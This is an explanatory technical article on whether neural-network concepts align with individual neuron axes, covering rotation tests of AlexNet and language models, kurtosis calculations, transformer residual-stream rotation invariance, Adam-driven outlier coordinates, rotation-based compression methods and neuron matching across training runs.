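Bau and colleagues took Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion as their default hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, interpretable concepts appear along most directions, so a random rotation should change which concepts match individual units but leave the number of matched concepts about the same. If training instead aligns concepts with individual units, rotation should reduce that number.

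*Network Dissection* applied a random rotation Q to the conv5 activations f(x), with every rotation of the 256-dimensional space equally likely, and scored the units of Qf(x). The number of distinct concepts matched by individual units fell by 80%.

They also tried partial rotations. A rotation in 256 dimensions splits into rotations in 128 separate planes, each with its own angle. The matrix Q^α rotates each plane by a fraction α of its full angle, so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 is the complete rotation. The number of concepts fell gradually as α increased, as we would expect if axes close to the originals keep part of their match with a concept. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation 10 times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The count fell in both, but more in the scene network, which started with more labelled units. Retraining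 the later layers on the rotated layer's output gave almost the same accuracy as before.

The 80% figure is based on a count, so it does not measure how much worse the average label became. A unit whose IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.035 disappears from the count, but one that drops from 0.25 to 0.05 stays in. Rotated units that share a label also count only once, so the number of distinct concepts can fall faster than the number of labeled units.

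Something similar may happen during ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values over small groups of images. This network had far fewer concept detectors than the version without batch normalisation, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). They suggest, only as an intuition, that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

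### Whether the scoring rule could produce the fall

Szegedy and colleagues' top images remain a challenge because the sets for random directions look coherent. Zhou and colleagues examined this by comparing the best original unit with the best rotated unit for each of five concepts. For most concepts, the original unit had both the higher IoU and the more consistent top images. For heads, however, the rotated unit's top images also looked highly consistent, and it could be identified as the poorer detector only from its IoU over the whole data set. The earlier observation was therefore sound for at least some directions, but top images cannot distinguish a good detector from a direction that looks consistent only in its top images.

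Another objection is that the vocabulary is limited. A unit that tracks something missing from Broden gets no label, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, and a rotated unit might track a coherent visual pattern that has no English name. However, the original and rotated units are compared against the same 1,197 concepts. If named concepts had no connection with the axes, rotated units would match them about as often as the original units do. The test therefore supports the conclusion that named concepts align better with AlexNet's own axes than with rotated ones, but it does not show whether rotated units respond to coherent patterns without names. The conclusion about named concepts is the relevant one for a claim such as "this neuron encodes cats".

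The two thresholds are harder to defend, because neither 0.5% nor 0.04 has any special justification. Zhou and colleagues reply that a different IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. That supports comparisons between networks, but for the rotation test it would be better to compare the whole distribution of IoUs before and after rotation, which requires no cut-off. The 0.5% activation threshold also favours units that are weakly active on most images and strongly active on a few. Rotation tends to destroy that pattern for reasons unrelated to the concepts being labelled.

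### Why mixing units weakens their labels

A unit that is usually quiet and occasionally very active has a heavy-tailed distribution, and excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. For a reading y with mean μ and variance σ²,

excess kurtosis = E[(y − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3,

where E stands for the average over inputs. The 3 is there so that a Gaussian distribution, the usual bell curve, has a value of 0. A unit that reads 1 on 1.8% of images and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 50.

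Now take d independent units, each with variance σ² and excess kurtosis κ, and shift them so that their means are zero. Read the layer along a direction v of length 1, which gives y = v₁h₁ + … + v_d h_d. When we expand y⁴ and take the average, every term containing a unit to an odd power vanishes, because the units are independent and have mean zero. This leaves

E[y⁴] = (κ + 3)σ⁴ Σvᵢ⁴ + 3σ⁴(1 − Σvᵢ⁴) = σ⁴(3 + κ Σvᵢ⁴).

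The variance of y is still σ², so its excess kurtosis is κ Σvᵢ⁴.

The sum Σvᵢ⁴ is 1 when v lies along an axis. In the cat and car example, the 45-degree rotation brings it down to 1/2, and for a direction spread evenly over d units it is 1/d. To find its average over random directions, draw d independent Gaussian numbers gᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide them by the length of the vector g that they form. The length is independent of the direction, so

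E[vᵢ⁴] = E[gᵢ⁴]/E[|g|⁴] = 3/(d(d + 2)).

Adding this up over all d units gives 3/(d + 2), and the expected excess kurtosis along a random direction is

3κ/(d + 2).

With κ = 50 and d = 256, excess kurtosis drops from 50 to about 0.6 after rotation. The rotated unit's activations are close to normally distributed, and the top 0.5% are just the tail of that distribution.

Suppose all 256 units are detectors of the kind just described, each for its own concept and each active on 1.8% of images. A concept's original unit has an activation 7.5 standard deviations higher on images with the concept than on images without it. A typical rotated unit gives that detector a weight of about 1/16, which shrinks the gap to about half a standard deviation. Even the best of the 256 rotated units for this concept usually has a weight of only about 0.19, for a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. A probe on the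 whole layer can still recover the concept perfectly, but no single rotated unit detects it well.

If the activations were jointly Gaussian, rotating the axes would not change the excess kurtosis, because every weighted sum of jointly Gaussian coordinates is Gaussian and has zero excess kurtosis. If the coordinates were also uncorrelated and had equal variances, a rotation would leave the whole distribution unchanged, so no statistical test on the activations alone could find the original axes.

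Real units are not independent. For example, a unit for fur and a unit for cat faces will often fire on the same photograph. Such redundancy makes excess kurtosis fall less under rotation. If the 256 units are 64 groups of four identical units, a random direction mixes only 64 distinct signals, and the expected excess kurtosis is 3 × 50/66, or about 2.3. A factor shared by every unit can prevent the fall entirely. If the values of Gaussian units all triple on half of the inputs, perhaps because those images have high contrast, the excess kurtosis is about 1.9 along every direction. If a few units have much larger variances than the rest, they dominate almost every random mixture, so the rotated units resemble them.

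A unit can also have heavy-tailed activations without having a single meaning. For example, a unit that responds only to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs can be silent on most photographs and strongly active on a few. The calculation therefore explains why rotation would damage a layer of rare, specific detectors, but it can't show that a layer contains them.

### What the ReLU contributes

Godfrey and colleagues' theory of permitted rotations suggests that AlexNet's concepts might lie along its axes because the ReLU makes those axes different from other directions. Elhage and colleagues say that such a basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. If the ReLU is responsible, removing it should also remove the advantage of the original axes.

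Godfrey and colleagues tested this with three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to its own input and then applies a ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 without that final ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network of similar design that has no activation function at that point. The team scored the block outputs with Network Dissection under the same partial rotations that Bau and colleagues used.

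| Network | Activation function after the sum | Labelled units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| standard ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| modified ResNet-50 | none | about the same number |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

This supports the theory, but both networks without the ReLU had far fewer labelled units before rotation. Their counts had little room to fall, so the flat result for the modified ResNet-50 is weaker evidence than it looks. The low starting counts can't explain why the count rose in ConvNeXt and in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50. Unequal variance is one possible cause, though this is a guess. If a few high-variance units carry a nameable concept, rotation spreads that concept over many units, and several of them may then get the same label. The modified ResNet-50 is the better comparison because ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many other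 ways.

Removing a ReLU both removes the incentive during training to align features with the axes and stops negative values from being clipped. Clipping makes activations heavy-tailed even without training. A Gaussian pre-activation with mean zero has an excess kurtosis of 0 before a ReLU and about 2.4 after it. The original and rotated axes could therefore differ statistically even in an untrained network.

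*The Spotlight Resonance Method* separates the two effects by rotating the activation functions. George Bird trained small autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These networks compress an image into a short list of numbers, then reconstruct the image from that list. He examined the compressed layer, which had no activation function directly before it, so clipping could not shape the values there.

The measurement needs no concept labels. For each pair of the activation function's axes, it sweeps a direction through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, it records the share of activation vectors whose cosine with the direction is at least 0.9, or within about 26 degrees of it. If the activation vectors cluster around the axes, the share rises each time the direction passes an axis. The criterion is strict, because a vector that close to an axis has at least 81% of its squared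 length in that coordinate.

Before training, the share of test images was close to zero at every angle, but after training it rose near the activation function's axes and fell away from them. In one network with 24 neurons, the peaks reached about 90% in some planes and stayed near zero in many others. Bird ran the same sweep along random axes and along the standard axes of another network, and found no comparable pattern. Since training produced the pattern and nothing clipped the values, the networks must have learned to place activation vectors along or directly opposite the axes that their nonlinearities used.

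The evidence that these axes correspond to concepts is much weaker. Bird hand-picked a few neurons and compared their responses to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. One responded negatively to ships and aeroplanes and positively to frogs, horses and deer, which he interpreted as distinguishing woodland from sea and sky. He interpreted another as a detector of round eyes that may also respond to car headlights by mistake. He calls these interpretations subjective, and some neurons showed no such pattern. The experiments also cover only small autoencoders, so they establish a cause of alignment but not its strength in a large network.

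If nonlinearities favour certain axes, networks that use those axes might also perform better. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the training objective. The term rewarded some networks for similarity to a reference network's axes and penalised others for it. At every layer they tested, the rewarded networks classified images more accurately, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But the similarity measure also reflects a layer's overall geometry, so the penalised networks may have lost useful geometry along with the axes. The result therefore does not isolate the value of the axes.

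### Language models and newer vision networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional vision networks and is old by the standards of the field. Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013, Bau and colleagues in 2017 and Godfrey and colleagues in 2022. The 80% fall in AlexNet is not an estimate for a current language model. Current models are mostly transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between words or image patches, and MLP layers have hidden neurons with a nonlinearity. Both kinds of layer read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream.

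Recent work on MLP neurons mostly addresses the question indirectly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. This shows that neurons are useful units of analysis, but the paper compares them with features from sparse autoencoders, and a comparison with randomly rotated neurons would answer a different question. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to the orientation of edges, justifies tracking individual MLP neurons through training by arguing that the nonlinearity fixes their axes. Like the argument from the intertwiner group, this one is based on the architecture and doesn't show that concepts tend to align with those axes.

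Some evidence suggests that other directions can represent single concepts more clearly than a language model's neurons do. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compare a neuron's weights with every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. They observe that when a neuron has a single coherent concept, the comparison scores have high kurtosis because a few vocabulary items stand out from the rest. They rotate the neuron's weights to make this kurtosis as high as possible and use the resulting directions to describe the neuron. In head-to-head comparisons on two language models, their descriptions did two to three times better than descriptions based on activations. This kurtosis is taken over vocabulary items with the weights fixed, so the formula 3κ/(d + 2) for activations does not apply to it.

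In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat of the rotation test in language models, using the residual streams of 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the same partial rotations Q^α as Bau and colleagues, but a different score. For each linguistic feature, they found the unit that correlated with it most strongly on one set of examples, then measured that unit's correlation on another set. The score needs no cut-off, and the separate examples prevent the choice of the best unit from inflating it.

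The features included whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and how people rate words for sensory and emotional qualities. The table shows how far the average correlation fell after a full random rotation.

| Feature | Fall in correlation | Models in which the original axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| grammaticality, averaged over 12 tests | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
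| category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The original axes consistently score slightly higher than random ones, but far below the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring rotation, and it beat the original axes in all 12 models on every feature set, by a much larger margin than the original axes beat random ones. A single rotation fitted to all the features at once did as well as separate rotations. This is not very surprising, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room to give each of a few dozen features its own axis.

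These numbers can't be compared directly with the 80% fall in AlexNet, because they are changes in average correlation, with no cut-off to magnify them. But the two kinds of network do seem to differ. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across networks trained on natural images and sounds, even those with different architectures and training objectives. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes in such networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do.

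The team also encountered the shared scale factor that distorts the kurtosis calculation. In most of the models, the first token of a text, and sometimes the last, had an activation vector orders of magnitude longer than the others. These tokens inflated the results until the team excluded them. Even without them, the original axes kept their small advantage. The ReLU explanation for AlexNet cannot directly account for this advantage, because the residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately.

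## Why transformer residual coordinates are a special case

De Varda and colleagues found that a language model's own residual axes match linguistic features slightly better than random axes do. Nothing in the architecture explains this advantage. Every part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, so we can apply any rotation to the stream and adjust those matrices so that the model's output stays the same. In a ReLU layer, we can only reorder the neurons.

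### Rotating every matrix at once

A transformer language model first looks up a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream x. Each attention or MLP block then updates the stream:

x ← x + W_out f(W_in n(x))

Here W_in reads from the stream, W_out writes to it, f is the block's nonlinear computation, and n normalises x. In an attention block, f also moves information between tokens. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U turns n(x) into a score for each possible next token.

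Suppose for now that n only divides x by its length, so n(x) = x/|x|. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that the following edits leave the output unchanged for any orthogonal matrix Q.

| Part of the network | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| embedding of token t | e_t | Qe_t |
| every matrix that reads from the stream | W_in | W_inQᵀ |
| every matrix that writes to the stream | W_out | QW_out |
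| every bias added to the stream | b_out | Qb_out |
| unembedding | W_U | W_UQᵀ |

To see why, follow x through the network. After the first edit, the stream holds Qx. Rotation preserves length, so n(Qx) = Qn(x), and the edited reading matrix gives

W_inQᵀQn(x) = W_in n(x).

The function f therefore receives the same inputs and produces the same activations a. The block adds QW_out a to Qx, which gives Q(x + W_out a), the rotated version of the original sum. This repeats in every block until the Qᵀ in the unembedding cancels the Q. All the blocks must use the same Q because the stream adds their outputs.

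The table below works through one block with a two-coordinate stream and the 45-degree rotation R from the cat and car example. The block has a single ReLU neuron, which reads along (1, 0) and writes along (0, 1).

| Step | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| stream before the block | (3, 4) | (−0.71, 4.95) |
| after division by the length, 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99) |
| the neuron's reading weights | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
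| the neuron's activation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| what the neuron adds to the stream | (0, 0.6) | (−0.42, 0.42) |
| stream after the block | (3, 4.6) | (−1.13, 5.37) |

The rotation changes both residual coordinates but not the neuron's activation, because it cancels before the nonlinearity. The same is true of every MLP neuron in a transformer, so the neurons keep their axes and their values on every input. Findings about MLP neurons and residual coordinates can look alike in a paper, but the network's function ties only the neurons to particular axes. *IRIS* distinguishes the two and uses residual coordinates only as a baseline that requires few assumptions about the network.

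Rotating each attention head's value vectors separately also leaves the model's output unchanged if the head's output matrix undoes the rotation. This works because the head only averages its value vectors across tokens before applying the output matrix, without acting on individual coordinates. A claim about one coordinate of a head's value vectors therefore depends on the choice of basis as much as a claim about one residual coordinate does.

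### What the normalisation layers add

Real normalisation layers do more than divide by length. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned gain gᵢ. Rotating x doesn't change its root mean square, which is its length divided by √d, but the effect of the gains generally depends on the basis because they scale each coordinate separately.

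Suppose the gains in the example are (2, 1). The original network turns (0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 0.8). The rotated network turns (−0.14, 0.99) into (−0.28, 0.99), which is (0.5, 0.9) when we rotate it back. The next matrix receives a different vector, so the output changes.

We can fix this by moving the gains into the next matrix before rotating. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the block computes W_in D n(x), so we replace W_in with W_in D and set every gain to 1. When several matrices take the same normalised vector as input, as the query, key and value matrices do in attention, we multiply each of them by D on the right. The gains of the final normalisation layer go into the unembedding. A model that shares one matrix between its embedding and unembedding then generally needs two separate ones.

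LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. This removes the part of x along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this direction as the reason LayerNorm does not permit arbitrary rotations. In the cat and car example, the all-ones direction of the rotated layer corresponds to (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates, so subtracting the mean after the rotation would delete the cat unit.

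Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by subtracting the mean earlier. They change the embeddings, and every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, so that each adds only vectors with a mean of zero. The stream's mean is then always zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect.

| Part of the normalisation | Compatible with every rotation? | Where to move it first |
|---|---|---|
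| division by the length or root mean square | yes | nowhere |
| a separate gain for each coordinate | no | the matrices that read next |
| a separate offset for each coordinate | no | the biases of the layers that read next |
| subtraction of the mean | no | the embeddings and everything that writes to the stream |

In the usual design, unequal gains make the axes look special in one weights file, but another file with every gain set to 1 computes the same function. This works only if there is a weight matrix next to each set of gains to absorb them. If a model applies gains to a block's output just before adding it to the residual stream, no matrix comes between the gains and the addition, so those gains tie the function to the original axes.

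### Outlier coordinates in trained models

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is surprising if the function does not depend on the residual axes, since one might then expect training to ignore them too. In that case, a feature would point in a random direction and add only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, or about 3% in a stream with 1,280 coordinates, so no coordinate should stand out.

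Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. They called any value above 6 or below −6 an outlier. On a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier.

They also measured kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation vector, instead of across inputs as in the AlexNet calculation. If features point in random directions, this kurtosis should be 3 (an excess of 0). They found values far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

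Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm, the only operation in the standard architecture that treats the residual axes differently from other directions. They trained a model without mean subtraction and with one gain shared by all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of its activations was similar or higher.

Another possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the team applied the joint rotation to a trained model. The loss increased slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs. Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. One model used the same rotation every time a layer read from or wrote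 to the stream, while the other used a separate rotation for each read and each write.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the axes where the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | far above 3 | far above 3 (these are the same axes) |
| one shared rotation | about 3 | about as high as in the ordinary model |
| independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

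All three models learned equally well, so a transformer does not need special coordinates to perform well. In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers appeared along the axes of the layers' weights instead of the axes of the residual stream. With independent rotations, the layers had no axes in common and the outliers nearly vanished, which suggests that outliers normally come from many layers acting together.

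The remaining candidate explanation was the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute the outliers to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps for each weight separately. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not train a model with a different optimiser, so they leave open another mechanism.

### How Adam depends on the axes

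Training repeatedly computes a gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size. Adam keeps a running average mᵢ of each weight's gradient and a running average vᵢ of its square, then changes the weight by

−η mᵢ/√vᵢ,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for having seen only one gradient, mᵢ = gᵢ and vᵢ = gᵢ². The ratio is then +1 or −1, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, however large or small its gradient is.

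Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). We can compute the step in the original axes, or rotate the gradient by R, compute the step in the rotated axes, and rotate the result back. The table leaves out the step size and the minus sign.

| Method | Gradient in the axes used | Step in the axes used | Step in the original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, original axes | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
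| gradient descent, rotated axes | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) | (3, 1) |
| Adam, original axes | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Adam, rotated axes | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step whether it works in the original or the rotated axes, because RᵀRg = g. Adam changes both weights equally when it works in the original axes but only the first weight when it works in the rotated axes. Two networks that compute the same function, one with rotated weights, will therefore follow different paths if we continue training them with Adam.

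A later experiment compared the optimisers directly by training the same 12-million-parameter language model on short children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Momentum adds up past gradients, which rotate along with the axes, so this version of gradient descent doesn't depend on the choice of axes either. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near 0 throughout training, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is much stronger evidence that Adam is the cause than the process of elimination, but it comes from one very small model. It also doesn't explain how steps like those in the table eventually produce a few very large coordinates.

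Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so the rule does not determine which ones become outliers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this property for MLP neurons. If the neurons are reordered before training, Adam produces the same trained network with its neurons in the new order. The same argument applies to residual coordinates if they are reordered throughout the network. If a model has an outlier at coordinate 812, it is at that position because of the random starting weights.

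Newer optimisers may change the picture. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, describe the Adam family as dominant in training frontier models, but report growing interest in methods such as Muon and SOAP, which treat each weight matrix as a whole. They show that simplified versions of these methods amount to taking an Adam-like step in rotated axes:

ΔW = −ηS f(SᵀG)

Here G is the gradient of a weight matrix, f is the Adam-like rule, and S is a rotation computed from G. If we replace G with QG, then S becomes QS, and the step ΔW becomes QΔW. The step therefore rotates with the weights, as it does in gradient descent. This suggests that models trained entirely with such methods have weaker outlier coordinates, though only experiments can confirm it. Developers often still use Adam for the embeddings and the unembedding, which write to and read from the residual stream directly.

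### Unusual coordinates and meaningful ones

An outlier coordinate need not represent a concept. Suppose one coordinate of a 1,280-coordinate vector is 20 for every input, while the others vary normally with a variance of 1. The kurtosis across coordinates is then about 74, but the large coordinate carries no information because it never changes. A random rotation lowers the kurtosis to about 3, yet a linear probe on the whole residual stream can still read every concept it could read before.

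Adam could explain the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the original axes, because its updates treat those axes differently from random ones, but no one has shown that it does.

We can better locate a concept in the residual stream by describing its position relative to the network's weights. The unembedding gives each token a direction, and the stream's component along that direction contributes to the token's score. When we rotate the stream, the unembedding rotates too, so this contribution stays the same.

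*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) studies where 12-layer models with 125 million parameters hold their concepts. Oskin passes each block's output through the final normalisation and the unembedding, then measures the angle between the resulting token scores and the model's final scores. Because the angle is between scores, rotating the residual coordinates and the weights together leaves it unchanged. For attention blocks, the angle is between 75 and 96 degrees in every layer. For MLP blocks, it stays near 85 degrees for most of the network, then falls to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

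Oskin proposes that this separation protects the prediction, because attention averages information from many tokens and would otherwise blur their predictions together. To test this, he rotated the value vectors in attention by 10 degrees towards the unembedding directions. This increased the loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size. When he repeated the test without averaging across tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05, so the damage came from the averaging. The ratio also fell to 16 for rotations of 40 degrees, which are large enough to harm the model in any direction.

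In Oskin's experiments, the network depended much less on the particular axes it used for these concepts than on the angle to the unembedding. He chose a random basis before training and added a term to the training objective that encouraged the earlier layers to use it. The layers adopted that basis, and the models performed as well as before. However, the models were small, and his averages leave out training runs that failed, including four of the nine ordinary ones.

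In 2026 work on larger language models, Guda draws a similar distinction between coordinates made unusual by training and geometry related to what the model does. Guda measures the stream relative to the unembedding direction of the token that the model predicts. This direction lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the stream varies most across prompts. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within about one degree of perpendicular, so these angles don't show a striking separation. If anything, the predicted token's direction is slightly closer to the main directions of variation than expected by chance.

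Guda's interventions give more direct evidence. They scrambled a small set of high-variance directions at each generation step by applying a fixed random rotation within that set. The output first departed from the original after an average of about 1.2 tokens. Scrambling 12 random directions took about 23 tokens to change the output. However, high-variance directions carry more of the activation vector, so scrambling them usually moves the vector further, which could explain part of the difference.

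### Compression methods that rotate the stream

Engineers use the joint rotation to make language models smaller and cheaper to run. The weights they deploy can therefore have different residual coordinates from the weights researchers studied.

SliceGPT rotates the residual stream to order its coordinates from most to least variation, then deletes the last ones. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the best rotation differed between blocks, so they use a separate one for each and add a small matrix to translate the stream from one to the next. As a result, coordinate 812 can stand for a different direction in each block. At 25% slicing, Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its average score on a set of reasoning and common-sense tasks. By contrast, deleting just a few of the smallest coordinates in the original axes made the model's text predictions collapse.

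*ProcrustesGPT* (2025) generalises the method by searching for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress in other ways.

Other methods rotate the stream to help with quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits. A common 4-bit scheme divides the range between the largest value and its negative into 14 equal steps. If one coordinate is 20 and the other 1,279 are around 1, each step is about 2.9, and most of the ordinary values round to zero. After a random rotation, the largest coordinate is usually only about 4 and each step is about 0.6, so rounding loses much less information.

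*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries differ only in sign. This spreads each original coordinate equally over all the new ones. The method first moves the normalisation gains into neighbouring matrices, then builds the rotation into the weights. With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy.

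*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) learns the rotation instead of choosing it at random. In Llama-2 7B, the kurtosis of the activations was above 200 in many layers and fell to about 3 after a random rotation. The choice of rotation still mattered, because quantisation rounds the coordinates, which depend on the rotation. Across 100 random rotations, the accuracy of the 4-bit model varied by up to 13 percentage points, even though all 100 versions compute the same function at full precision.

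*DFRot* (2024) reports that rotation does little to reduce rounding errors for one kind of outlier, the rare tokens with extremely large activations. De Varda and colleagues had to exclude the same kind of token.

These methods are in practical use. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) announced the release of versions of its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models for phones, some of them made with SpinQuant. Red Hat's *LLM Compressor 0.7.0 release recap* (2025) describes a tool that adds such rotations to a model's weights and records them in its configuration file. Red Hat's *LLM Compressor 0.9.0* (2026) describes a later version that extends the rotations to more of the attention calculation. We can't tell from the availability of these tools how many deployed models use them, but we can't assume that a given model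 has kept its original axes.

Suppose a researcher finds that residual coordinate 812 of a published model tracks a concept, and a company deploys a version rotated with a Hadamard matrix. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the new coordinate 812 mixes all the old ones, each weighted by 1/64 or −1/64, so the finding no longer holds for that coordinate.

The rotation Q preserves the concept but moves it from coordinate 812 to the direction given by column 812 of Q. Projecting onto that direction gives the original value, apart from rounding. Someone who has both sets of weights but not Q can estimate Q by finding the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. The estimate needs an adjustment if the conversion also subtracted the mean from the embeddings, and it cannot recover any part of the direction that SliceGPT has deleted.

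Findings about MLP neurons usually carry over more easily because the nonlinearity still acts on the same axes. But QuaRot and one version of SpinQuant apply another Hadamard rotation after the nonlinearity, just before the matrix that writes back to the residual stream. A researcher who records that matrix's input will see mixtures of neurons rather than the individual activations the nonlinearity produced.

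## Whether a neuron finding survives retraining

A compression tool can change a model's coordinates without changing its function, but training changes both. Developers may train the same architecture again from new random weights, so that the new network shares only its design and perhaps its data with the old one. Or they may start from the weights the researcher studied and train the model further, for example to turn a base language model, which continues text, into one that follows instructions.

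### Pairing up the neurons of two networks

Neuron 137 in one training run doesn't correspond to neuron 137 in another, because where a cat detector ends up depends on the random starting weights. Researchers therefore match neurons by behaviour. They run the same inputs through both networks and compute the correlation between the activations of each neuron in network A and each neuron in network B. A correlation of 1 means the two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion.

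| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Brown and colleagues summarise such a table with the permutation correlation. It pairs every neuron in A with a different neuron in B so that the total correlation is as high as possible. For n neurons with variance 1, the average is

(1/n) max_p Σᵢ corr(Aᵢ, B_p(i)),

where p ranges over all possible pairings. In the example, the best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which gives (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6. A2 would fit B2 better, but A1 needs B2 more. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons score 1.

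Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers from different random weights and made the networks up to 32 times wider. At infinite width, the starting weights would stop mattering and the permutation correlation between the two networks should reach 1, but it hardly changed over this range. At all but the narrowest widths, it was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. One possible reason, which the paper does not test, is that untrained neurons respond mostly to broad properties such as brightness, and do so similarly in any two networks. Whatever the reason, a permutation correlation between trained networks means little unless it is compared with the correlation between untrained ones.

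Successful weight averaging is weak evidence that two wide networks have the same neurons in a different order. A popular argument for that view is that if one reorders one network's neurons to match the other's and averages the two sets of weights, the averaged network often works well, and works better the wider the networks are. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also improves with width without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is untrained. Wide networks seem to tolerate the other network's weights as a kind of noise.

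Sharing the early layers had a much larger effect. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its first few blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Two shared blocks were enough to raise the permutation correlation significantly, both in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The two ConvNeXts also became more interchangeable, in that accuracy fell less when the early layers of one fed directly into the later layers of the other.

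The team suspected that the residual stream carried the shared axes forward. They tested a ResNet-20 with no nonlinearity on its residual stream and got about the same result as with an ordinary ResNet-20. A purely linear stream is therefore not the cause, but both networks had skip connections, which could still contribute.

### The minority of neurons that recur

An average over a whole layer can hide a few excellent matches. If 5% of neurons have a partner with a correlation of 0.9 and the rest have one with a correlation of 0.2, the average is 0.235, barely above the 0.2 it would be if no neuron had a good match.

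Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. They correlated every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and counted a neuron as universal if it had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal. These usually had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families, including neurons that predict that the next token will belong to a particular set.

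A second line of work calls recurring neurons "Rosetta neurons" and defines a match without a fixed cut-off. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) paired units in vision models when each was among the other's five most similar units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) requires each neuron to be the other's single best match. Under that rule, A1 matches B2 and A3 matches B3 in the example. A2 has no match because its best partner, B2, correlates better with A1.

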